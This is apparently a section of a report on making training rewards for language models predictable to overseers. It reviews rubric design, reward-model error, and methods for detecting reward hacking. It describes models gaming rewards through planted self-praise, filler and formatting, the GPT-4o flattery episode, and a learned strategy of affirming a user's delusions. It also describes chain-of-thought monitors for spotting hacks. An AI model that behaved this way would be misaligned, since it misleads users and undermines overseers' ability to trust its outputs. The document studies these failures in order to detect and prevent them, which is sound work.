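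Kaplow argues that rules take more work to write than standards, because somebody has to decide the right answer in advance. They take less work to follow and enforce, because people and courts have to interpret a standard every time they apply it. Rules are therefore worth the effort when similar cases come up often, and standards suit cases that are rare or varied. Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of complexity. A rule can contain many exceptions, and people who complain that rules fit badly are often comparing a simple rule with a complex standard.

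In a rubric, "says that an adult must not take more than eight tablets in 24 hours" is a rule, and "gives safe advice" is a standard. Mahmoud and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt in each of five passes through the data, so they used each rubric to score only about 80 answers, which is very few to justify an expert's time. But a ban on invented citations would apply to every prompt. Kaplow's reasoning therefore favours carefully written rules for faults that recur across prompts and standards for what is particular to one prompt.

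The comparison with law is weaker for loopholes, because a standard gives less protection when a fixed grader applies it than when a court does. Standards let a court stop a taxpayer who obeys the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. The taxpayer gets few chances to test how the court will interpret a standard, whereas a policy can test a grader thousands of times, and training reinforces whatever the grader scores highly.

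### What developers have chosen

Developers face this choice when they write down how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts clear rules and decision procedures with cultivating judgement, and mostly takes the second approach, explaining what Claude should consider and why. Anthropic compares this with trusting experienced professionals instead of giving them rigid checklists. In the accompanying announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic accepts that rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable", and uses them as "hard constraints" on a few especially high-stakes behaviours. But it also worries that a model will apply rules badly in situations nobody anticipated.

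OpenAI gives explicit rules a larger role in its Model Spec, a public description of intended behaviour that it updated in August 2026. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small set of hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. OpenAI argues that instructing a capable model to be helpful and safe isn't enough, because intelligence doesn't settle which values should give way when they conflict. Written rules also give people something specific to debate, such as which requests a model should refuse.

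OpenAI wants the document to let people "form accurate expectations about behavior" and point to the text when something surprises them, an aim very close to predictability. OpenAI also suggests that if a rule is good and one reader writes an answer to a realistic prompt, another reader should be able to tell whether the answer follows the rule.

The case for judgement is strongest in situations the writers could not foresee, and the case for rules is strongest where people need to rely on a decision or challenge it. The two companies' positions overlap, since both have a few absolute prohibitions and OpenAI also gives its models lists of considerations to weigh in unclear cases. OpenAI accepts that explicit rules will never cover everything that matters. In August it removed outdated guidance for models that didn't reason before answering (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026), so some detailed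 rules are useful only until models improve.

Neither document is a reward signal. OpenAI leaves the exact training recipe out of the Model Spec and acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec. Someone who has memorised the Spec knows how the model is meant to behave but could still mispredict the reward. Relying on a model's judgement instead of rules doesn't remove this problem, because training still needs some way to score that judgement.

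### Hard rules, separate scores and layers

Developers can combine predictable and unpredictable parts in one reward. The housing charity could have a program look up every section number and reject answers that cite nonexistent sections, then use the reward model to score the rest. An overseer wouldn't need to understand the reward model to predict that an answer with an invented section number would be rejected.

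A reward model's zero has no special meaning, so the rule has to score a rejected answer below all the others in its group. If the honest answers score −0.3 and −1.1, a score of 0 would make the rejected answer the best. The rule also covers only what the program can check, so the policy could learn to cite real sections that have nothing to do with the question.

Reporting the parts of a reward separately helps even if training still adds them up. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training, the total rubric score rose from 29.2% to 42.7%. Separate totals for what answers included and what they avoided would have shown that only the first improved. People may also find the parts easier to predict. They can fairly easily tell that a longer answer will be more complete and less concise, but it is much harder to tell which effect will be larger. A multi-objective reward model also scores each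 part separately.

To predict the total, the overseer also has to know how training combines the parts. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) mention a method called GDPO that standardises each part within a group of responses before adding them. Suppose one answer scores 0.82 for accuracy and 0.1 for brevity, while another scores 0.80 and 0.9. With equal weights, simple addition gives 0.92 and 1.70, so the second answer wins. If these are the only two answers in the group, standardising makes the 0.02 lead in accuracy count as much as the 0.8 lead in brevity, and the answers tie, which someone who had read only the weights would not expect.

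Another compromise is to put criteria in layers. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, use four: nice-to-have, should-have, must-have, and contraindications, which are things an answer must avoid. Each layer has a higher starting weight than the one before. After each stage of training, the method raises the weights of groups of criteria that the policy often fails and lowers the others:

$$w_k = \omega_h\, e^{\tau_g}, \qquad |\tau_g| \le c$$

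Here *ωₕ* is the starting weight for layer *h*, *τ_g* is the adjustment for a group of similar criteria, and *c* limits the adjustment to the logarithm of the smallest ratio between the weights of neighbouring layers. With starting weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8, no weight can more than double or fall by more than half, and a further constraint keeps the layers in order. The method can also reword a criterion, but it must not change the requirement.

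An overseer can therefore rely on a must-have being worth more than a comparable should-have, whatever the current weights, but an answer that meets the must-have can still lose. If the weights have moved to 3 for must-haves and 2.9 for should-haves, an answer that meets two should-haves beats one that meets only a must-have by 5.8 to 3. As with the painkiller rubric, the remedies are a larger gap in weight or a cap on the score.

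MetaRubric improved accuracy on the medical benchmark PubMedQA by 6 to 20 points over ordinary rubric training. However, it also made the grader check that each answer contained the required information and supported it, so the gain doesn't show that layers help. The check matters because when Fan and Yoon deleted the content that a criterion required, GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82% of cases.

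### Changing the criteria as the policy trains

A policy can learn a shortcut because the same criterion rewards that shortcut every time. Yang and colleagues' method, Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, but always keeps at least three. It grades all answers to a prompt in the same step on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. Evaluations use the full rubric.

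Suppose a response is ahead of its group's average by *δₖ* on criterion *k*, which has weight *wₖ*. If training drops each criterion independently with probability *f*, the response's total lead *u* has

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

A response can lead by 4 points on one criterion or by 1 point on each of four. When half the criteria drop out, its lead averages 2 points either way. But in the first case the lead is either 0 or 4, while in the second it is usually between 1 and 3. The signal is noisier for a response that depends on a single criterion, which may slow the learning of shortcuts. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and haven't established that it explains their results.

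They trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, then graded answers to new questions with different rubrics. The table shows the average scores it gave, in per cent, for training steps 400 to 600.

| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
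| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The improvements in medicine are small enough to be due to chance. Nearly every figure comes from a single training run, but the researchers repeated the medical run in which they dropped half the criteria for the 4-billion-parameter model. It scored 23.1 the second time, so the 3-point gain disappeared. The largest model's gains of 6 and 7 points in science are more convincing, though they also come from single runs. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria made the largest model slightly worse, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little.

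Dropout mainly slowed the decline after a policy had reached its best score. In science, the largest model peaked at 67.5% without dropout, well above the later averages in the table. A team that stopped at that peak would have done better than one that continued training with dropout, but spotting the peak requires regular checks with a stronger grader, which cost 20 times as much per answer.

Choosing criteria at random makes individual training steps harder for people to predict. Suppose a rubric has six criteria worth one point each. Answer A meets the first four, and answer B meets the last three, so A wins by 4 to 3 on the full rubric. If three criteria are dropped at random, A wins 50% of the time, B wins 20%, and they tie 30%. An overseer who always predicts A will be wrong about half of the individual steps, although she is right that A has the higher average score.

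People can remove even that uncertainty. The program chooses the criteria from the prompt's identification number and the training step, so anyone with the records can work out which ones counted. The grader still judges every criterion, so the score on the full rubric is available too. The policy isn't given the step number or the list of chosen criteria. If the developers keep and share these records, people therefore lose very little when the criteria are unpredictable to the policy.

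Dropout may make the trained policy easier to predict. Late in the science training without dropout, every answer reached the maximum length, and many consisted mostly of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Few people who read the rubrics would have expected that. Policies trained with dropout wrote more varied text, but nobody has tested whether people can predict their behaviour better than that of policies trained without it.

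The method can't add missing criteria, so if a rubric has no criterion for false claims, no selection from it will either. Random selection can also remove the most important criterion in a given step. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting some criteria from dropout, which would combine the method with hard rules, but they have not tried it.

A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped independently, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time, so meeting the requirement usually still earns points. Dropping them as a block raises the chance that all three disappear to 50%. Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in six comparisons, but in the one case with repeated runs, ordinary dropout scored higher in the earlier pair.

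The grouping could be more useful to people than the dropout, because it would give them a simpler description of the reward without changing it. In one medical rubric, 16 criteria about a child's elbow injury fell into five groups, three of them about age. An overseer can remember five requirements more easily than 16, and adding up the weights in each group would show how much the rubric rewards talking about age.

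### Choosing for a particular task

How detailed the criteria should be depends on how much harm a bad answer can do and whether people can recognise one. No experiment has compared the options below, so they rest on the arguments and evidence so far.

| | People can check the answers | People often can't check them |
|---|---|---|
| **Little harm if wrong** | Detailed rubric or learned score, with regular checks of the answers | Learned score or a few broad criteria, with limited training |
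| **Serious harm if wrong** | Hard rules for dangerous errors, a detailed rubric for the rest, and a separate check that never enters training | Rewards only for the parts people can verify, limited training, and a person making the decision |

Developers of an assistant that suggests recipes can use a reward that nobody predicts well, because cooks will soon notice bad recipes and a few bad ones do little harm. It is harder to judge whether a short story is moving, and breaking that judgment down into criteria would probably reward the wrong things. A learned score may be the best option available, but developers should keep the policy close to the model it started as, because they might not notice when the score stops reflecting quality.

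The reward for advice about medicines needs to be more predictable. Pharmacists can say which doses are dangerous, so the rubric should include hard rules against recommending them that no number of other points can outweigh. The detailed part of the rubric should put substantial weight on avoiding errors. Pharmacists should also compare some answers without the rubric, to look for faults it leaves out.

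The hardest case is serious advice that people can't check, such as whether a tenant should take a landlord to court. The result may take a year, and even then it won't show whether the advice was sound. Simple criteria don't solve this, because an overseer can correctly predict a high score for advice that is persuasive and wrong. The charity could reward the assistant for quoting the law accurately, setting out the tenant's options and stating what is uncertain, all of which a housing lawyer can verify. The lawyer should then recommend whether to go to court.

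## Checking predictions again as training proceeds

An overseer who accurately predicts a reward before training has shown that she understands it for the responses in the test. Training then changes what the policy writes. Developers may also add a signal or change how the signals are weighted partway through, and habits the policy learns from one reward can appear in answers that reward never scored. Her test result may therefore be out of date even while the average reward keeps rising.

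### When the policy leaves the tested responses

Suppose the housing charity's assistant writes three kinds of answers, and the reward model scores the two common kinds correctly but badly overrates the third, which is rare.

| Answer | True value | Reward | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 70% | 0% |
| Unhelpful | 0 | 0 | 29.9% | 0% |
| Relies on an invented court ruling | −1 | 3 | 0.1% | 100% |

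Before training, the reward model's average error is 0.1% of 4 points, or 0.004. After training, the average error is 4 points. The average value of an answer has fallen from about 0.7 to −1. An overseer who checked her predictions on 100 ordinary answers would have a 90% chance of seeing no invented rulings.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A low enough average error guarantees a good policy, but how low it must be depends on the data. For any fixed level of error, however small, a reward model can meet that level on some realistic datasets and still lead to a bad policy. In the charity's case, the error would have to be below 0.002 to rule out invented rulings scoring highest. Fluri and colleagues also showed that similar problems remain when developers penalise drift from the starting model.

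An overseer's accuracy is also an average over the tested responses, so it has the same weakness. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the gap between reward and true quality widens as the policy drifts from the reward model's training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) lists determining when it is safe to optimise an imperfect reward among the field's most important open problems.

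The usual training dashboard shows the average reward and the drift from the starting model. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that both can look normal while quality falls. Only an evaluation outside the training loop shows the decline, and developers often run one only at the end, or not at all.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, however, that wrong scores barely affect training if the starting model is very unlikely to write the outputs concerned. This is compatible with the example because the proof covers only a run of limited length, and the highest starting probability it allows shrinks exponentially as the run gets longer. An invented ruling that the starting model has a 0.1% chance of writing might therefore be harmless in a short run and take over in a long one.

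Errors in the reward can even help training. Suppose most of the assistant's early answers are worthless, some only tell the tenant to ask a housing adviser, and very few are fully correct. An accurate reward would give the referrals a middling score, and because they are more common than correct answers, training could get stuck on them for a long time. A reward that scored referrals too low would push the policy towards correct answers sooner. The low score would surprise an overseer, but correcting it could slow training down.

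Shang and colleagues' proofs concern a simplified policy with a single prompt. They also tested the idea on language models, using measures of reward quality that count only the harmful errors. These measures usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain ranking accuracy did, though sometimes only weakly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that a reward model that ranked every response correctly could train a worse policy than less accurate ones, because it gave different responses nearly the same score.

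A reward can also stay accurate as the policy changes. The reward in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) was a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer was right. The researchers compared it with an answer key for all 25,600 answers in each run. The average gap between the estimated probabilities and the share of answers that were right was 0.074, about half that of a more conventional judge. Throughout the 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy. The run was short, the policy was small, and the questions had known answers, so a reward for open-ended advice might not stay as accurate. But the check is a good model for retesting because it used the policy's own answers from every stage of training.

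### Where the goblins came from

ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin" began with a reward for a playful personality, and OpenAI took months to trace the cause. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI started checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

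A few months later, staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. A second investigation found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which made them about 78 times as frequent per response as elsewhere.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. That percentage counts datasets, so it doesn't show how often those outputs scored higher in individual comparisons or by how much.

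The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as mentions of creatures became more common in those outputs, they increased by nearly the same proportion in outputs without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI also found many such mentions in the data for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen responses. Some of that data comes from earlier models, so a new model can learn a habit that a reward produced in an earlier one.

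OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of goblins and other creatures, and filtered training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it used these words more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. When employees noticed this in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction there. According to Eastern Eye's *What caused ChatGPT to start using goblin references in its responses*, the instruction was not to mention goblins or the other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

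Nobody ran a prediction test, so whether one would have caught this is a matter of judgement. A test on ordinary pairs before training would probably have missed it, because few of the responses would have contained goblins. People reading the Nerdy instructions might well have predicted that whimsical metaphors would score highly, but hardly anyone would have thought to make a contrast pair with and without a goblin. A retest partway through training would have had a better chance of catching it. If overseers had compared high-scoring and low-scoring outputs from the current policy and counted the words that differed, the creatures would probably have appeared near the top of the list, much as they did in the Codex comparison.

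No prediction test could have caught the goblins' spread to ordinary conversations by itself, because the Nerdy reward didn't score those conversations and there was no score to predict. Someone had to look at the outputs to find the goblins there.

Goblins are at least visible. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge's preference between two animals, such as elephants and tigers, passed to the policy through the judge's scores. To find out which part of the scores carried the preference, the researchers had two judges with different preferences score every output, and trained the policy on

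$$r = c + \alpha s$$

*c* is the mean of the two judges' scores and *s* is half the difference between them. If one judge gives 0.62 and the other 0.58, *c* is 0.60 and *s* is 0.02. Setting α to 1 gives the first judge's score, and setting it to 0 removes the judges' disagreement. In both set-ups tested, removing the disagreement stopped the preference from passing to the policy, although the disagreement made up only a few per cent of the variation in the reward.

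An overseer could therefore predict nearly all the variation in a judge's scores and still miss the part that transmits the preference. But the effect is fragile. In one case, it disappeared when the researchers reworded the sentence that gave the judge its preference.

### When good changes combined badly

The update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in 2025, more flattering combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them individually. They included better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that memory sometimes made the flattery worse.

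Suppose a candid reply scores 0.5 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes to the reward reduces that lead by 0.2. After any one change, the candid reply still leads by 0.3, so a team that tested the changes separately would see it win every time. After all three changes together, the flattering reply leads by 0.1.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name flattery as the problem. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, but none of its required pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the good results, despite the testers' unease.

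The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was too eager to please. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the measurements look good and only testers' impressions reveal the problem. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try new versions early.

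This too is a judgement, but a prediction test would have had a better chance here than with the goblins, because people had already thought of this fault. Overseers could have written pairs of candid and flattering replies, predicted which reply in each pair would score higher, and then scored them with the full combination of signals. If the new reward had changed which reply won, even a few dozen pairs might have shown it. Testing the thumbs-up signal alone would have been less useful, because the fault seems to have come from the combination.

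The test would have missed any flattery that came from memory instead of the reward. It might also not have changed the decision to launch, since OpenAI went ahead despite a warning from people who knew the model well. A team that retests a reward therefore needs to agree in advance which results will stop a run or a release.

### Finding when hacking begins

In real training it is hard to say when reward hacking started, because nobody knows the true quality of every output. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get round this by planting the fault themselves. Their training environment, CHERRL, uses one grader to apply the rubric and another to detect a chosen feature, such as an answer that praises itself. The reward is

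$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha b$$

where *b* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and α is usually 0.5. An answer that earns 0.6 from the rubric and then congratulates itself gets 1.1, and so beats a modest answer that earns 0.9.

The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. For each task they planted four preferences, one per run: for particular words, for polite or reassuring closing phrases, for self-praise, and for a fixed format. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They dated its onset to the first step when both the extra reward and the share of high-scoring outputs with the planted feature passed set thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, which gave a range of steps for each run, and used the most common step as the reference onset.

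They then built a detection agent, a language model that could read the training logs and run its own analyses. They gave it the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores, but didn't tell it which preference they had planted. For comparison, they gave a simpler monitor three examples, including the policy's written reasoning, from each of 16 evenly spaced training steps.

| Task and planted preference | Reference onset, with range | Agent's estimate | Simple monitor's estimate |
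|---|---|---|---|
| Health, closing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 75 | missed |
| Health, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | missed |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | missed |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |

The agent's estimate was always within the range or at most six steps outside it, but the agent sometimes described the fault poorly. In the run that rewarded particular words in health answers, it blamed longer answers, although its evidence included the rewarded phrase "feel free". In the run that rewarded polite closings, it reported padding with comments about the answer itself. An overseer who acted on these descriptions might have added a length penalty and left the real fault in place.

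Overseers may also be able to estimate early in training when hacking will begin. On the instruction task, the policy was quickest to exploit the planted features that correlated with good answers in the first 60 steps. The odds of containing the rewarded words were 1.09 times as high for successful answers as for unsuccessful ones, and hacking began at step 116. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53, and hacking began at step 478. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers that contain it. If so, the charity should worry early about section numbers, because careful answers often contain them.

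The choice of outside test also matters. The self-praising health model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted preference. But the self-praising instruction model scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark, up slightly from 10.3 before training, so a team that relied on Arena-Hard would not have noticed a problem.

CHERRL tested only whether people could recognise a shortcut. Five of the researchers rated whether each of 120 outputs showed the shortcut not at all, weakly or strongly, without knowing the training step or the reward. All five gave the same rating to 85 of the outputs. They knew which shortcut to look for, so this doesn't show that people could predict a shortcut, or find one without being told what to look for.

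People can still learn from the agent's successful searches. The agent first compared outputs from the beginning, middle and end of training to find a suspicious feature. It then measured how common the feature was at widely spaced steps, and read more closely where the feature started to become more common. In one unsuccessful search, an agent using another language model mostly compared the first and last steps. It recognised the hacking but dated it to step 631 instead of 116.

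All the tests used finished runs, so the agent could see what happened after the onset. Spotting a shortcut during training would be harder, because the first few cases can look like chance. Each run also had only one planted fault, which left obvious traces in the text.

### Inferring a description from scored outputs

A training run's log also contains evidence about what the reward favours, because it records many outputs with their scores. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, October 2026) describes a way to use this evidence. Unlike a search for faults before training, the method can use outputs that the policy learned to write only because of the reward.

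1. Every ten training steps, the policy answers the same 50 prompts, which are not part of its training, and the researchers record the rewards.
2. After the run, they select the five prompts whose answers varied most in reward.
3. A language model reads these answers with their scores and writes eight possible descriptions of what the reward favours. It knows the stated purpose of the task, and the researchers warn it that the reward may not match.
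4. They put each description into the prompt of an untrained model and keep the one that raises its reward the most.

The last step is a stricter test than the one behind RewardExplainer's 92%, which an explanation could pass just by describing the winning answer. A description raises the reward of new answers only if the feature it names, or something that comes with it, is rewarded.

The method worked well on planted faults. One reward gave the policy a higher score for exceeding a word limit, and the chosen description gave the exact limit, 1,351 words. Another favoured responses labelled as coming from Google's Gemini over those from Anthropic's Claude, and the description included this preference. A third rewarded code that passed some but not all of its tests, and the descriptions were correct that faulty solutions scored highly.

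Its descriptions of a sound reward were less reliable. When code had to pass all ten tests, one description wrongly claimed that the reward favoured solutions resembling a reference answer and might reject valid alternatives. The selection step can't rule out such mistakes, because a description may raise the reward just by giving good advice. For the charity, "give the right deadline and cite the law" would probably raise an untrained model's reward more than "cite a section number", but it wouldn't reveal the fault. Overseers should therefore treat a description as a hypothesis and check it with contrast pairs.

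Yan and Hewitt then trained new models with the chosen description in half of the prompts. On average, the share of hacks that a monitor could spot from the models' written reasoning rose from 18% to 85%. The monitor also raised more false alarms about models trained on a correct reward.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) describes a related method that doesn't need a training run. A second language model repeatedly rewrites the policy's instructions, keeping versions that earn more reward, while the policy's parameters stay fixed. The final instructions describe in readable form how to score highly. One reward in the paper favoured agreeing with a user's delusion only if the user's history showed that the user trusted AI. The optimised instructions spelled out this strategy, while models trained on the same reward by reinforcement learning rarely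 mentioned it in their reasoning.

Across three tasks, instructions that led to frequent hacking usually described the hack, according to language-model judges that agreed with two human annotators on 88% of a sample of labels. Deleting those descriptions reduced hacking and improved true performance. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many responses from the policy as optimising the instructions did, so a team could feasibly optimise instructions before training and again whenever it changed the reward.

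These results call for caution because, in most runs, the researchers told the rewriting model to look for hacks, and they chose tasks with hacks simple enough to carry out without reasoning. Training can also teach a policy things that no instructions would, so finding no hacks in the instructions doesn't prove that the reward is safe. Neither study tested whether people who read the descriptions became better at predicting the reward.

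### A schedule for retesting

No study has compared schedules for retesting people's predictions. The schedule below is a suggestion for a run of about 600 steps, based on the evidence above.

| When | What to sample | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Ordinary pairs, contrast pairs, and answers from a short trial run or optimised instructions | Measure how well overseers predict the reward, and write down which features they expect to become more common |
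| Every 25 steps | All the logged answers | Have a program track length, common phrases and the features on the list, and compare high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones |
| Every 100 steps, and whenever one of those counts jumps | 50 pairs of current answers with different scores, and 50 pairs of an old and a new answer to the same prompt | Overseers predict the first set, and an expert who can't see the scores or dates picks the better answer in the second |
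| After any change to the signals, their weights, the grader or the prompts | The same, scored with the full combination | Finish the test before training continues |
| Before release, or before reusing answers as training data | Answers from settings where the reward did not apply | Look for features that have become more common there too |

The 25-step interval comes from CHERRL, where the earliest onset was at step 68 and most shortcuts spread quickly once they appeared. A team that checked only every 100 steps might not have found a shortcut until it was well established. Other runs may need a different interval, since the number of answers per step and the amount each step changes the policy can vary.

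Earlier runs give a team only a rough idea of when hacking will begin. In the *SimHack* experiments, five real runs of a training recipe predicted the typical onset in five more runs of the same recipe with an average error of about 24%. The simulator's error was 11% after learning from ten runs of a much smaller model. It also helped show that hacking takes over sooner when the policy writes more answers per prompt, or when training moves from easy problems to hard ones. A team that makes either change should start checking earlier.

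The first set of 50 pairs should come from prompts whose answers received clearly different scores. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, 57% of the groups of answers were all right or all wrong, and the policy learned almost nothing from those groups. As in the test before training, overseers should say which answer is better as well as which will score higher. The six retests would cover 600 pairs and take about 30 hours at three minutes per pair.

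*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends automatically tracking other things, including how scores are distributed, how often different graders disagree, and which answers get an unusually high reward but do poorly on an independent check. These answers are good candidates for people to read. The paper also advises developers to number each version of everything that affects the reward, including the grader's prompt and the way scores are combined. Without that record, an overseer whose predictions suddenly got worse couldn't tell whether the policy or the reward had changed.

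The clearest reason to pause a run is that the new answers earn a higher reward but the expert prefers the old ones. If the two were equally good, the expert would pick the old answer in 32 or more of 50 pairs only about 3% of the time. Over six retests, though, the chance of at least one such result would be about 18%. The team should therefore pause training and have the expert judge another 50 pairs before deciding whether to abandon the run.

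A second reason is that an undesirable feature is becoming more common and contrast pairs confirm that it raises the reward. The team shouldn't wait for average quality to fall, because the feature may be widespread by then. For advice that could seriously hurt someone, a single dangerous answer with a high reward should be enough, such as the painkiller assistant recommending twelve tablets a day and getting nearly full marks.

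A fall in overseers' accuracy is a reason to investigate, but it isn't enough reason to stop training. Overseers may be failing to predict harmless errors, or the policy's answers may have become too similar to rank easily. If accuracy holds steady, overseers may just have got used to a faulty reward, so steady accuracy isn't enough reason to continue either.

The team should write these rules down before the run, along with the name of someone who can stop it and who isn't responsible for finishing on time. Correcting the reward after stopping may not be enough, since the policy has already learned the habit. It is safer to return to a version saved before the feature began to spread, and to remove answers produced after that point from any data meant for the next model.
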